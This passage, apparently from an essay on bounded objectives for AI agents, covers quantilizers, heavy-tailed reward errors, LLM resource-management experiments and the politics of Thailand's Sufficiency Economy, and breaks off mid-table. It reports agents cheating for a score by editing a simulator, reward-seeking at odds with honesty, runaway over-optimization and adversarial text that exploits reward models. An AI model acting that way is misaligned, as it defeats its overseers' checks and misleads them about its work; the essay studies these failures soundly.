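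The last column shows a different penalty, Rényi divergence, which *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends. Its order is adjustable, and higher orders punish large increases in likelihood more severely. At order 1 it is the KL divergence. As the order goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest factor by which any answer's likelihood increases, so limiting it to log(1/q) gives the quantilizer's rule. Zhang and colleagues prove that for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, a fixed limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the gain in proxy reward finite.

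They also tested the penalties on a small language model. They made the scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs, and measured true quality with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. Under the KL penalty, true quality rose and then collapsed as training went on. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it mostly rose and levelled off. However, the heavy tails were artificial, and raising scores this way does not change their order, so best-of-n and a quantilizer that scores finished answers would have chosen the same answers with the original scores.

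Whether real reward models have heavy tails is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models and found scores consistent with light tails, even when they searched for text that would get undeservedly high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring such text 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average reward while incurring a large KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues describe a more recent attack, TOMPA, which searches directly over tokens and finds nonsense that gets abnormally high scores. A more capable AI would probably be better at finding such text.

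Capping likelihoods limits harm but doesn't make the proxy informative. Kwa and colleagues considered an agent that picks at random from all answers scoring above a threshold, which resembles a quantilizer with a small q. If the errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back down to that of the reference model, because nearly all the top scores are errors. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising. With heavy tails, then, lowering q eventually gives no improvement over the reference model, while the limit on expected harm, 1/q times the reference model's, keeps rising.

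A bounded reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart, since a score with a maximum can't have extreme values. The bound has to apply to each answer's score. Kwa and colleagues warn that capping only the average reward would make things worse, because a model already near the cap would still gain by reducing its KL penalty, and rare, extreme errors are the most efficient way to do that.

### How hard to push

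More recent work tries to keep the benefits of strong selection when the proxy is reliable. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge a method by how often people would prefer its answer to one from the reference model. They assume the reward model usually agrees with people about which of two typical answers is better. On this measure, best-of-n is as good as any method if n is well chosen, but it still gets worse when n is too large.

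Their remedy is a penalty that applies only to the extent that answers become more than M times as likely as before. They prove that with the right settings, this version performs as well as any method and doesn't deteriorate no matter how many answers the model writes. If M is 1/q, a q-quantilizer incurs no penalty, so the method is close to a softer form of quantilizing, though the designer still has to choose M.

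The best strength may also differ from one question to the next. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate the shape of the reward distribution for each question and select more cautiously when the tail is heavy. Their method did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tests. Their scores have a maximum, and by a heavy tail they mean that many answers score close to it, which differs from how Kwa and colleagues use the term. If Hsu, Lei and Chen are right, using a single value of q for all of an agent's work will make selection too cautious for some tasks and not cautious enough for others.

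### Custom as a base distribution

The designer of a quantilizer has to choose a base distribution and q. Moderation traditions have more to offer on the base distribution. For instance, an AI that advises farmers could use records of New Theory farms. It could rank the farm plans by how much water they leave at the end of the dry season. It would then recommend one at random from the best tenth, so some family would already have lived with a plan like it.

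The records would need some correction because few farmers in the area Taranet studied adopted the method without material support. The sample would probably consist mainly of farms that had help digging their ponds, and a family without such help might not be able to copy them.

Right livelihood, the Buddhist principle of earning a living without harming others, could serve as a filter on the base distribution. It traditionally excludes trade in weapons, living beings, meat, intoxicants and poisons. A quantilizer never selects an action that has zero probability in its base distribution, whatever the value of q, so it is well suited to firm prohibitions. But people trade in all these things, and a distribution learned from their behaviour would include that trade. The designer would have to remove it by hand and decide borderline cases, such as whether a pesticide counts as a poison.

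"The middle way" is less help with q. It recommends avoiding extremes, but a quantilizer favours the better-scoring part of what people do, which can be at one extreme. Suppose 100 farmers each use a different amount of fertilizer, from 1 to 100 kg per rai, and the proxy is the size of the harvest, which rises with every kilogram. A 0.1-quantilizer recommends between 91 and 100 kg. Some farmer uses each of these amounts, but none of them is moderate. If the score peaked at 50 kg, as in Lim's welfare function, the same quantilizer would recommend roughly 46 to 55 kg. The moderation would come from the objective, and q would only determine how close the agent had to get to the peak.

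SEP's principle of developing in steps suggests a way to set q, but not which value to choose. A designer could begin with q = 1, so that the agent simply imitates people, and lower q in stages while checking the results. Khalaf and colleagues' method is a more exact version of this procedure for qualities that people can measure. The checks would often miss rare harms. If ordinary behaviour causes an accident once in 1,000 decisions, a 0.5-quantilizer could cause one in 500. At that rate, a trial of 100 decisions would have an 82% chance of showing no accidents.

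A quantilizer also copies the faults in the behaviour it samples, and it can magnify those that raise its score. Suppose lenders turn down one in 20 qualified applicants because of their ethnicity, and these refusals score well on a proxy for low risk. A 0.1-quantilizer trained on the lenders' decisions could turn down half of the qualified applicants and still satisfy its guarantee. The choice of whose behaviour to sample is therefore political, especially where custom protects an existing inequality. Changing q cannot remove a fault that everyone shares. If every farm in a district takes too much water from the same aquifer, every plan in the sample will do so too.

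## Experiments with current AI models

Most AI agents in use today are language models, which choose actions without the hand-written decision rule of an aspiration-based agent. Researchers can find out whether these models stop once they have enough only by testing them, and few have done so. The most direct tests are in *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini managed simple simulated resources.

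### Keeping a quantity within a range

Each model ran every test ten times, with 100 steps per run. At each step, the model received the current state and all its past actions and rewards, and replied with only a number or a pair of numbers.

The simplest test covered homeostasis, the way a body keeps its internal conditions stable. The model chose how many potatoes to eat while its internal level also rose or fell at random. Each potato earned a point, but whenever the level was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the gap. Both models largely succeeded and could wait without eating when the level was too high.

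The models did much worse with two such levels, although the levels were independent. They also struggled with a task in which they divided ten units per step between two stocks. Each further unit was worth less than the one before, and the model lost points if the stocks became unequal. The table describes four of the failed runs.

| Model | Task | When it went wrong | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
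| GPT-4o mini | Two levels to hold | Step 42, after a good start | One level 227 above its target |
| GPT-4o mini | Two levels to hold | Step 8, then faster from step 31 | One level 10,978 above its target |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two stocks to balance | Everything to one stock from step 11 | Stocks of 1,076 and 154 |
| GPT-4o mini, with a hint | Two stocks to balance | Everything to one stock from step 6 | Stocks of 125 and 1,105 |

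The models lost far more points through these mistakes than they gained. By the scoring formula, GPT-4o mini earned 325 points at step 99 of the second run for adding 325 units, but lost about 110,000 for being so far over the target. Claude 3.5 Haiku earned about 0.9 points for its last ten units and lost 460 for the imbalance. The fourth run included a hint that balancing the stocks was beneficial, which improved the results overall but did not prevent every failure.

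Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these runs to illustrate failures. They don't report how many runs failed, but some went well throughout. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the pattern, because failures begin at different steps and the favoured quantity varies. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but they could still have counted the failed runs.

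In the last test, the models harvested potatoes from a field that regrew faster when more remained, up to a limit of 20. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and slowed the regrowth. GPT-4o mini took too little. By the end of one run, the field was full and the model was harvesting 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation, although it could have taken 5 at every step indefinitely. This test rewards patience more than contentment, since a far-sighted agent that wanted as many potatoes as possible would do best.

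### Maximizing or repeating?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models drift towards acting like runaway optimizers. But as they point out, the action that earned the most reward in these tests was also the desired one. An agent that maximized its total reward would therefore have passed. The prompts also told the models to "optimise for the best rewards". The tests show whether a model can respect a bounded objective, but not whether it would pursue one mildly.

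The failures may have more to do with repetition than with maximizing. When GPT-4o mini began to accelerate, it added 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and 35. In the fourth run, its allocations to the first stock were 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Claude 3.5 Haiku's allocations rose from 4 to 9 one unit at a time, paused briefly, then went to 10. These look like a model continuing a number series. A switch to maximizing one stock would not explain why the allocations rose in steps, and the rotation of 2, 3 and 4 potatoes was repetitive but not greedy.

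Pihlakas and Kuriakose list "self-imitation drift" as one of several possible explanations. Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract gives only this explanation and calls it an open question why the drift occurs only when there is more than one objective.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suspect that developers train models on simple sums of several rewards. If two qualities count equally and a model has ten units of effort, a simple sum gives 10 whether the model splits the effort evenly or puts it all into one quality. Adding the square roots instead favours the even split, which scores about 4.5, compared with 3.2 for putting everything into one quality. They propose training models on rewards of this second kind, but have not tested whether it would help.

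The work began at a hackathon in early 2025 with two small models from 2024 that could not reason in writing before they answered. Nobody appears to have published a repeat on a model from 2026. Today's leading models are far more capable and may well pass the tests. Pihlakas and Kuriakose worry that reasoning models could be more prone to drift, because they undergo more reinforcement learning and often go over the same problem repeatedly, but this is also untested.

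A more recent experiment, *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026), also used older models. Five language models followed a changing target temperature for about six hours, making one decision a minute. In some runs, the prompt also included an instruction to use the heater or the fan as little as possible. The two best controllers were GPT-4o and Qwen-3 14B, a small open model. A similar set-up could test the repetition hypothesis. If a model holds two levels steady when given only the current readings, but drifts when also given its past actions, repetition is probably the cause.

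Letting a model set its own target may make matters worse. Pihlakas and colleagues cite slot-machine experiments by Seungpil Lee and others in which language models went bankrupt much more often when they could choose their own target amounts and bets.

### Knowing when to stop

Some tasks have no measurable point at which the result is good enough, so the agent has to judge when to stop. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models started from an empty prompt and repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. Each model did three runs in each of three modes, including one aimed at improvement and one aimed at happiness, for 54 runs in total.

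Claude Opus 4.5 settled on a final version of its prompt in every run, usually within three rewrites, while GPT-4o almost never settled. GPT-5.1 tended to make its prompt longer, especially when aiming for happiness, although it reused most of the previous version's vocabulary each time. Whether a run ended depended more on the model than on what it was trying to improve, which suggests that a model's readiness to stop comes largely from how developers build and train it. But the models had no set standard to reach, so Claude's early stops don't show that its instructions were good enough.

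*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) deals with agents that keep searching after they have judged their results to be useless. The researchers tried several ways of getting mostly small models to act on their own judgments:

- When they gave Qwen3-8B permission to answer without evidence, it stopped earlier but indiscriminately. On questions whose source started working after three failures, it answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time.
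- When they stated a limit on the number of steps, agents tended to stop at the limit.
- When they stated the stopping rule or the cost of searching, no model did as well as it did when a program enforced the rule.
- When they kept a running count for the agents, the agents still didn't stop on the count. One model scored higher than under the enforced rule, but only by stopping early whatever the evidence.

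These results support the SatisfIA project's choice to keep the decision rule outside anything the agent learns. A small model can correctly classify more searching as pointless and still continue, so a designer who needs the search to stop should have a program stop it.

Training can also help. *CaRT* (2025) teaches a model to compare the benefits of stopping and continuing before it decides. In both kinds of task tested, the trained model chose better stopping points than the original model or one trained by ordinary imitation. However, it stops when it expects further information to be worth too little, as a maximizer would. Like Simon's seller with the ideal acceptance price, it would keep going as long as each further step seemed worthwhile.

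### Thresholds for language model answers

A developer can apply thresholds when choosing among a model's possible answers, instead of asking the model to be moderate. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, a method that maximizes one quality while holding others above set levels. It works while the model is producing its answer, so developers can change the levels for each user without retraining the model.

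Suppose a model could give four answers, with the following invented scores, and the developer requires at least 5 for harmlessness.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| D | 3 | 9 | 12 |

A system that adds the scores picks A, which is the least safe. SITAlign's rule picks B, the most helpful answer that meets the threshold. A satisficer that requires 5 on both scores could pick either B or C.

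SITAlign therefore uses only half of Simon's idea. His job-seeker set a minimum for each quality and maximized none of them. SITAlign is based on a view of people as optimizing their key goals while the rest only have to be acceptable. It has the same weakness as any maximizer whose objective leaves something out. If helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, it will tend to choose answers that barely meet the harmlessness threshold. If the harmlessness score is one point too high, B's true score is 4 and it should have failed. The developer could raise the threshold to 6 to allow for this error, and the rule would then pick C.

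### Buddhist-inspired prompts

*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (Laukkonen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment to draw on Buddhist ideas. It proposes building four principles into AI systems. Mindfulness means monitoring one's own reasoning for hidden goals and biases, and emptiness means treating goals and beliefs as open to revision. Non-duality means not seeing oneself as fundamentally separate from others, and boundless care means wanting to reduce suffering everywhere.

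One experiment tested how contemplative instructions affect the safety of GPT-4o's answers. It used 100 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful requests on subjects such as self-harm and hate speech. GPT-4o answered each prompt under seven conditions. In the baseline condition it received only the prompt, and in the other six it also received contemplative instructions, either on a single theme or on all the principles together. Another language model then scored the answers on seven safety criteria.

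Most of the contemplative prompts scored significantly higher than the baseline. The reported effect size is d = 0.96, a difference in averages of almost one standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical answer with contemplative prompting was safer than about 83% of baseline answers.

The baseline had no extra instructions, so the comparison can't show whether the Buddhist content mattered. An equally long prompt asking the model to think carefully about possible harm might have worked just as well. The scoring model may also have rated answers higher for sounding caring.

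Laukkonen and colleagues also report an effect of more than 7 standard deviations on cooperation and joint reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An effect of that size means the contemplative and ordinary results barely overlapped. Such a large effect is less surprising in a language model than in people, because a model given the same prompt often behaves in nearly the same way each time. Joint reward normally rises when the players cooperate, so the two measures are closely related.

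Neither test measures moderation. A model can refuse harmful requests without being capable of judging how much of a harmless thing is enough, and a player who always cooperates may still be trying to get as many points as possible, so a model that passed both tests could fail the two-level potato task.

The principles have little to do with quantity. Emptiness is the most relevant, because an agent that holds its goals lightly might be less likely to pursue one to an extreme. Boundless care is closer to maximizing. Laukkonen and colleagues want the system's concern to widen as its abilities grow, and suffering is unlikely ever to run out, so they are in effect proposing an unbounded objective. Payutto's *mattaññuta*, knowing the right amount, would suit a test of moderation better.

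No published experiment appears to have used SEP or Buddhist economics as the specification for an AI model. Researchers could easily run a simple one by repeating the potato-field test with three different prompts: the official definition of SEP, general advice of the same length to be careful, and the single instruction "Let the field fill up to 20, then take five potatoes a step." If the SEP definition worked no better than the general advice, and the numerical instruction worked best, the philosophy would have added nothing beyond the numerical limits.

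### What models learn to pursue

A prompt is only one influence on a model's behaviour. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to do whatever its grader rewards, which may differ from what its users want. The two usually agree, so we can't tell which one a model is following just by observing it. A model that followed its grader would be like Jones, Payutto's researcher who works for money. It would obey an instruction to stop at enough only to the extent that it expected its grader to reward stopping. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this kind of reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In some of their experiments, completing a task conflicted with being honest.

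A trait can also spread through training without the grader ever rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology,

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w,

where z is how strongly an attempt shows the trait, w is how much that attempt influences the next round, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. The researchers trained a small artificial agent with a reward that depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait that tended to accompany quality became more common, one that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer, and the equation predicted both changes closely. If none of the agent's actions showed the trait to begin with, training could not create it.

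An agent's tendency to stop at enough could disappear in this way. Suppose an agent stops at its target in 10% of its attempts and continues past it in the rest. The grader counts output, so stopping earns 6 points and continuing earns 8. If each attempt's influence is proportional to its score, the covariance between stopping and score is −0.18 and the average score is 7.8. The share of attempts that stop falls to 7.7% after one round and to about 0.6% after ten. If the grader deducted enough points for going past the target, the share would rise. The designer therefore has to put the upper limit in the training score as well as the prompt.

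### Cheating for a score

Cheating rates give some idea of how far an agent will go for a score, but they depend on how testers define and detect cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts an agent as cheating in its own evaluations if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The institute never specifically prompted the models to cheat. Another language model reads the full record of each run and flags violations. Because it can miss some, the institute treats its rates as lower bounds.

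An agent that cheats ignores limits on its means, which is different from pursuing too much of something. Marklund and colleagues' grid agent had a bounded goal, to pass a fixed set of tests, but it cheated by editing the simulator. Conversely, an agent could follow every rule and still fill a warehouse with potatoes if no rule forbade it.

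## Whether moderation is a political ideology

Somebody has to decide how much is enough before an agent can stop there. In Thailand, many of the people who promoted moderation were generals, ministers and courtiers, and critics argue that the doctrine helped them keep poorer people's demands down. A designer who borrows from SEP needs to know whether this criticism applies to the idea itself or only to the people who used it.

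### From royal advice to constitutional law

SEP became a partisan cause in the fight over Thaksin Shinawatra, prime minister from 2001. Thaksin gave villages loan funds, suspended farmers' debts and introduced medical care for 30 baht, while courting big investors. The state planning agency had already built its five-year plan for 2002 to 2006 around SEP. Suehiro writes in *State Modernization vs. Social Development* that the agency therefore had to carry out two opposed programmes at once.

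The army overthrew Thaksin in September 2006, and the coup's leaders wrote SEP into an interim constitution. In an article republished by the news site Prachatai, Chanida Chanyapate and Alec Bamford explain that the generals meant SEP as an answer to Thaksin's supposedly excessive spending and risk-taking. *The Junction of Economic Ideologies* (Trisadikoon, 2024) describes how later constitutions kept it.

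| Constitution | Economic system | Role of SEP |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Free market with fair competition | None |
| 2007, after the 2006 coup | Free and fair market | The state must promote it and govern by it |
| 2017, after the 2014 coup | Shared growth and self-reliance, with no mention of a free market | Guiding philosophy of the economy |

These clauses guide governments, but citizens can't sue to enforce them. The 2017 drafters thought that free trade let the better-off exploit their advantages. They also wanted to curb the popular spending programmes of Thaksin and his sister Yingluck, who was prime minister from 2011 to 2014.

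### The case against the doctrine

UNDP published its first report on SEP in 2007, while the military-appointed government was in office. Kevin Hewison, a scholar of Thai politics at the University of North Carolina, reviewed it harshly. A privy councillor and the head of the Crown Property Bureau, which manages the monarchy's wealth, had co-chaired the report's advisory panel. The chapter on Thailand's general progress used good data, but the chapters on SEP had almost none. Nearly all the success stories had begun before the doctrine existed.

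Hewison's main complaint is about class. The king who recommended moderation headed the wealthiest family in Thailand, with known institutional wealth of about $40 billion. The prime minister, General Surayud Chulanont, promoted SEP while owning foreign sports cars and luxury homes. Under the doctrine, people should live within their means, so the rich can go on enjoying their wealth while the poor have to make do. The 2007 report also warned that government "handouts" would undermine self-reliance. Hewison concludes that SEP justifies the very inequality that the report presented as a concern.

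The anthropologist Andrew Walker reached a similar view after four years of fieldwork in a village in Chiang Mai province. In Fah Diew Kan's *Andrew Walker* (2008), an interview with a Thai magazine, he calls SEP a "regulatory vision", meaning that it tells rural people how to behave instead of describing how they live. Villagers want education for their children, better houses, television and the internet, and local farming can't pay for all that. He finds it undemocratic to tell them that they shouldn't want such things, and hypocritical when the people saying so are extremely rich. He says middle-class people in Bangkok worried about farmers who spent 20,000 baht on a mobile phone, but much less about their own credit card debts.

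Walker also disputes SEP's rule that households must become self-reliant before they deal with the wider economy. On New Mandala, a blog he co-founded, he argues that most rural communities probably earn more away from the farm than on it. He thinks the rule reverses the real order, because wages from elsewhere often keep village farming going. Villagers told him that in the past they had run out of rice before the end of the year and walked over the mountains to buy more.

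The villagers Walker spoke to respected the theory because it was the king's, but didn't think it was relevant to them. A farmer with terrible television reception apologized for his "sufficiency TV". Another, whose corn crop had failed, said he would live off it in the spirit of SEP, and then threw it away. When people said they wanted a life of sufficiency, Walker asked whether that included a mobile phone, a television and sending their children to university, and they said yes each time. One woman said city people were telling the young to stay in the village because they feared competition for jobs.

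Walker links all this to "sufficiency democracy", the idea that rural people should limit their part in national politics as well as in the economy. He admits that the link is mostly in language and symbols. His one specific example is an interview in which the leader of the 2006 coup worried about vote-buying and wanted villagers educated in SEP. The village evidence is stronger on what people there wanted than on what the generals intended, and people in other villages may have felt differently.

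### Happiness and expulsion in Bhutan

Critics make a similar charge about Gross National Happiness, saying it has distracted foreigners from Bhutan's treatment of the Lhotshampa, its Nepali-speaking residents. In the late 1980s the government of Jigme Singye Wangchuck, the king who had introduced the idea, tightened citizenship rules and imposed the dress and etiquette of the dominant Buddhist culture. Over the next few years, around 100,000 Lhotshampa fled or had to leave, and most ended up in refugee camps in Nepal.

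The GNH index dates from 2008, so it can't have caused the expulsions. But it has a related fault, because it covers only people in the country at the time of the survey. Suppose a country has 100 people. Half count as happy and the other half have an average score of 0.6, so the index is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80. If ten people with an average score of 0.4 leave, the index for the remaining 90 rises to 0.84, although nobody's life has improved.

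An agent told to raise the index would have a reason to get unhappy people out of the country. A designer could prevent this by fixing the list of people who count before the agent starts and continuing to count those who leave. The choice of indicators matters too. One of Bhutan's 33 indicators covers traditional etiquette, part of the culture that the government had imposed on the Lhotshampa.

### The defenders' replies

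In *Generalising the Sufficiency Economy Concept*, Patrick O'Sullivan and Vasu Srivibha define having enough as the point where accumulating more would stop other people from exercising their own right to accumulate, or another right. This applies to both people and firms. They deny that SEP demands asceticism or self-sufficiency. An anxious person may save more than a carefree one, and a firm in a risky business may hold larger reserves. But they don't accept expensive tastes as an excuse for the rich to accumulate more.

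This rule constrains the powerful far more than "live within your means" does. O'Sullivan and Srivibha conclude that a profitable company should not dismiss a low-skilled 55-year-old in a depressed labour market, because that person will probably never find another job. They think private jets are almost certainly beyond sufficiency, since they emit about ten times as much per passenger-kilometre as commercial flights. A villager's phone would easily satisfy the rule.

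The definition is less exact than it looks. Driving a diesel car always harms other people's health a little, so a strict reading would forbid it. O'Sullivan and Srivibha don't want that. They say a political community should decide together how much pollution to accept, which means the definition itself doesn't set the limit.

Official accounts of SEP have changed as well. The 2024 report that UNDP produced with Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recommends proper taxes on high incomes and wealth, action against business monopolies, and more spending on welfare. These recommendations are almost the opposite of the 2007 warning against handouts. They are a good reply to the charge that SEP always favours the rich, but such a large change supports the criticism that SEP can mean anything.

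In practice, SEP seems to have done little to limit Thailand's largest fortunes. Suehiro calculates that the assets of the country's 20 richest families rose from 7.6% of GDP in 2009 to 29.0% in 2018. Governments throughout this period had a constitutional or official commitment to moderation. Income inequality fell somewhat over a longer period, but neither trend shows what would have happened without SEP.

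Trisadikoon suggests that the doctrine may have helped big business, because it condemns greed without requiring the state to protect competition. Regulators failed to deal effectively with two large mergers under the 2017 constitution. This is weak evidence, though, because the constitution still requires the state to eliminate unfair monopolies. The 1999 competition law also went unenforced under a free-market constitution, because business groups had seats on the board meant to enforce it.

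Chanyapate and Bamford criticize SEP's promoters from the opposite direction, because they think the idea was sound and the establishment diluted it. A bank and the stockbrokers' association examined their own operations and found no conflict with SEP, and economic planners decided that it meant the cautious budgeting they already favoured. SEP lost any coherent meaning and became an "all-purpose mush". Yet Chanyapate and Bamford say that some villages and networks had practised sufficiency for years and thrived through the 1997 crisis. They think taking sufficiency seriously would mean giving land to those who want to farm it and protecting forests and water. They also concede that a philosophy of "not too little, not too much" is of no use to people who have no choice but to live with too little.

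### Vagueness in court

In 2009, members of parliament argued before Thailand's Constitutional Court that a government decree to borrow money for economic recovery went against SEP, because many of the projects could wait. The prime minister, Abhisit Vejjajiva, replied that the government had ranked its projects by priority and that SEP required this.

The argument returned when Yingluck's government wanted to borrow two trillion baht for transport, including high-speed railways. A former finance minister testified that the plan did not fit SEP. The serving finance minister said it did, because each project would need a study of its economic, social and environmental effects. The transport minister also said it did, because the plan would spread development beyond Bangkok. One judge thought Thailand should get rid of its dirt roads before it considered high-speed trains. The court rejected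 the bill in March 2014. Wolfram Schaffar, a political scientist in Vienna, points out that the new military government took up the high-speed railway after the coup that May.

This is a fault in a specification. Two builders could give their agents the constitution's wording and the same railway plan, and one agent would approve the plan while the other refused. Formal precision fixes this. Part of the court case concerned a public debt ceiling of 60% of GDP, and two agents given that ceiling and the same figures would reach the same answer. They still couldn't determine whether 60% was the right ceiling, or whether trains mattered more than roads.

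When a rule is vague, the person with the most power also usually decides what it means on a given day. A written number makes it harder to change the standard without anyone noticing. But the villagers had found uses for the vagueness too. Fah Diew Kan quotes Walker as saying that he would certainly call a project a sufficiency project if he were asking local officials for money, and that the villagers were "not silly". Officials had meanwhile put new stickers on Thaksin's poverty schemes and renamed them sufficiency agriculture. An exact definition might have cost the villagers some of their funding.

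### Who may call a want excessive

Hewison's complaint about class still holds in a numerical example. Suppose a farming family that earns 100,000 baht a year wants a phone for 20,000, and a minister with an income of 100 million wants a sports car for 8 million. An assistant that manages both budgets could apply any of three rules.

| Rule | Phone | Sports car |
|---|---|---|
| Spend no more than 10% of a year's income on one item | No | Yes |
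| Spend no more than 100,000 baht on one item, whoever you are | Yes | No |
| Buy what you like unless it infringes other people's rights | Yes | Depends on which harms count |

All three rules are precise enough to program. The first is a reasonable reading of "within one's means", and it produces the result Hewison objects to. Writing it down is useful because it exposes the unfairness, but choosing among the rules is still a political decision.

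A ceiling can also do this by accident. The farm agent described earlier had an invented limit of 1,500 kg of rice a year, of which the family needed 1,200. The designer set the limit to stop the agent from going to extremes, but it also caps what the family can earn from rice, because they can never sell more than 300 kg a year. If rice sells for 10 baht a kilogram and the family has nothing else to sell, they would need nearly seven years to pay for the phone. A landlord with 50 such farms could sell 15,000 kg a year.

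It therefore helps to distinguish limits on the agent's conduct from limits on what its users may want. A rule against seizing a neighbour's water restricts the agent and protects someone other than the user, while a rule that a farmer shouldn't want a television protects nobody else. Walker's objection is to the second kind of rule, and it would apply with more force to an AI system, which could enforce one designer's idea of enough on millions of people.

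Buddhist economics makes this temptation stronger, because Payutto thinks many wants come from craving and do people no good. He may be right about many of them. But an outsider can't easily tell which, and an agent that refused to help with a want because it classified it as craving would be claiming an insight that Buddhists usually expect people to reach for themselves.

UNDP's 2024 report describes a better model: Vinai Suwanatri, a farmer in eastern Thailand who could not pay his debts in 1991. He began recording what his family earned and spent, and saw how much went on gambling, smoking and drinking. He changed his habits, grew food for the family first, and paid off his debts within three years. When neighbours later came to him for help, he encouraged them to examine their own lives in the same way rather than telling them what to do. This is one success story from a sympathetic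 source. Still, Vinai chose his limits and could have dropped them, so they differ in kind from limits that a minister sets for a village.

An AI agent could follow the same practice. It could show the family how much rice they would give up for the phone and let them decide. It could also hold a user to a limit the user set earlier, such as a monthly cap on gambling, with a delay before any increase takes effect. In both cases the authority comes from the person whose wants are in question. Limits that protect other people need a different source of authority, because a user can't be the only judge of how much river water to take.

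*Sufficiency as a value standard* proposes such a source. Like the Doughnut, it sets a floor of human needs and a ceiling of planetary limits, and it would judge an economy by these instead of by how well the economy satisfies preferences. The paper notes that what meets a need varies from place to place. A phone might be a luxury in one village and the only way to find work in another. The paper accepts that deciding which it is requires a separate method.

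### What silence does to the evidence

The political history of an idea doesn't show that the idea is false. Schaffar calls the regime that followed the 2014 coup reminiscent of European fascism in the 1930s, but he argues that SEP is not inherently authoritarian and became so only as rival elites fought over it. The farm plan's arithmetic supports his view, since the amount of water a pond loses to evaporation doesn't depend on the politics of the person who dug it.

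This defence works better for SEP as a principle than as a specification. If a principle is sound, it doesn't matter much that generals have misused it. But engineers judge a specification partly by how easily someone can misuse it, and SEP does badly by that standard because a junta, its opponents and a stockbrokers' association can all claim to follow it.

SEP's royal origin can also stop people from discussing it openly. Thailand's lèse-majesté law makes it a crime to insult the king, and since 1976 each offence has carried a sentence of three to 15 years. When UNDP's deputy chief in the country said that the 2007 report was meant to provoke a debate, The Economist, as quoted by New Mandala, replied that no debate was possible because any criticism of SEP might count as an insult to its author. Walker called the royal projects a "no-go zone" for critical analysis. According to Chanyapate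 and Bamford, some scholars also kept quiet because they feared that joining the discussion would look like support for the coup.

The Economist went too far. Trisadikoon, who works at a research institute in Thailand, wrote in a Thai law journal in 2024 that SEP may have become an elite project to make people content with poverty. But he explicitly avoids discussing whether SEP works, and most of SEP's harshest critics have written from universities abroad.

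An invented example shows how much this silence can matter. Suppose 80% of studies will favour SEP if it works, and 40% will if it doesn't. A favourable study then doubles the odds that SEP works. Now suppose researchers publish every favourable study but only a tenth of the unfavourable ones.

| | SEP works | SEP does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable share of all studies | 80% | 40% |
| Favourable share of published studies | 98% | 87% |

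UNDP's 2024 report cites a review of 20 studies that found positive links between the Sufficiency Economy Philosophy (SEP) and well-being. If researchers hold back most unfavourable results, readers will see mostly favourable studies whether or not SEP works, and each one raises the odds that it works by only about 12%. Twenty independent favourable studies would then multiply those odds by about ten, compared with about a million if researchers published everything. Nobody knows how many unfavourable results are missing from the SEP literature, so a designer can't tell how much weight the review deserves.

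This problem affects some evidence less. The survey of 80,000 households didn't mention SEP, so respondents had no reason to praise the king's idea, though the analysts still knew what they were testing. Precise claims also help, because anyone with a measuring pole can check how much water is left in a pond in April, but there is no similar way to check whether a village has achieved moderation.

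An AI agent that learns its thresholds from people can run into the same problem. If it asks each household whether its water ration is enough, and the village headman can read the answers, families who depend on him will say yes even if it isn't. The agent will then conclude that it has set the ration correctly. It needs answers that the headman can't trace, or evidence that doesn't depend on what people say, such as whether families are buying water elsewhere. A language model that learned about SEP from published Thai sources would probably take in the same one-sided record.

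### Limits that people set together

Several writers on both sides recommend democracy, as O'Sullivan and Srivibha do for pollution limits and O'Neill and colleagues do more generally. Chanyapate and Bamford argue in *On recent projects and experiences of the sufficiency economy* that SEP needs collective, democratically decided action, the political space for it, and public money that now goes to the private sector.

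Deliberation answers Walker's objection better than any formula can. Villagers who vote to limit their own fishing exercise power, some of which they would lose if the capital imposed the same limit. They also know things that planners don't, such as which families have no other food, and they can change the limit when it turns out to be wrong.

Thailand's record suggests that much depends on whether local people have real power to decide. UNDP's 2024 report describes a plan from the 1990s to give elected local bodies 35% of the government's budget. From the mid-2000s, power moved back towards the central government and from elected citizens to officials, and the country has only partly reversed this. Officials were therefore praising self-reliance while local people were losing control over their own affairs.

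Voting on thresholds also has a technical difficulty. Suppose three families share a reservoir that holds 100 units of water, and each wants 50 units for two of its three possible uses.

| | Crops | Fish | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First family | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Second family | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Third family | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Majority decision | 50 | 50 | 50 |

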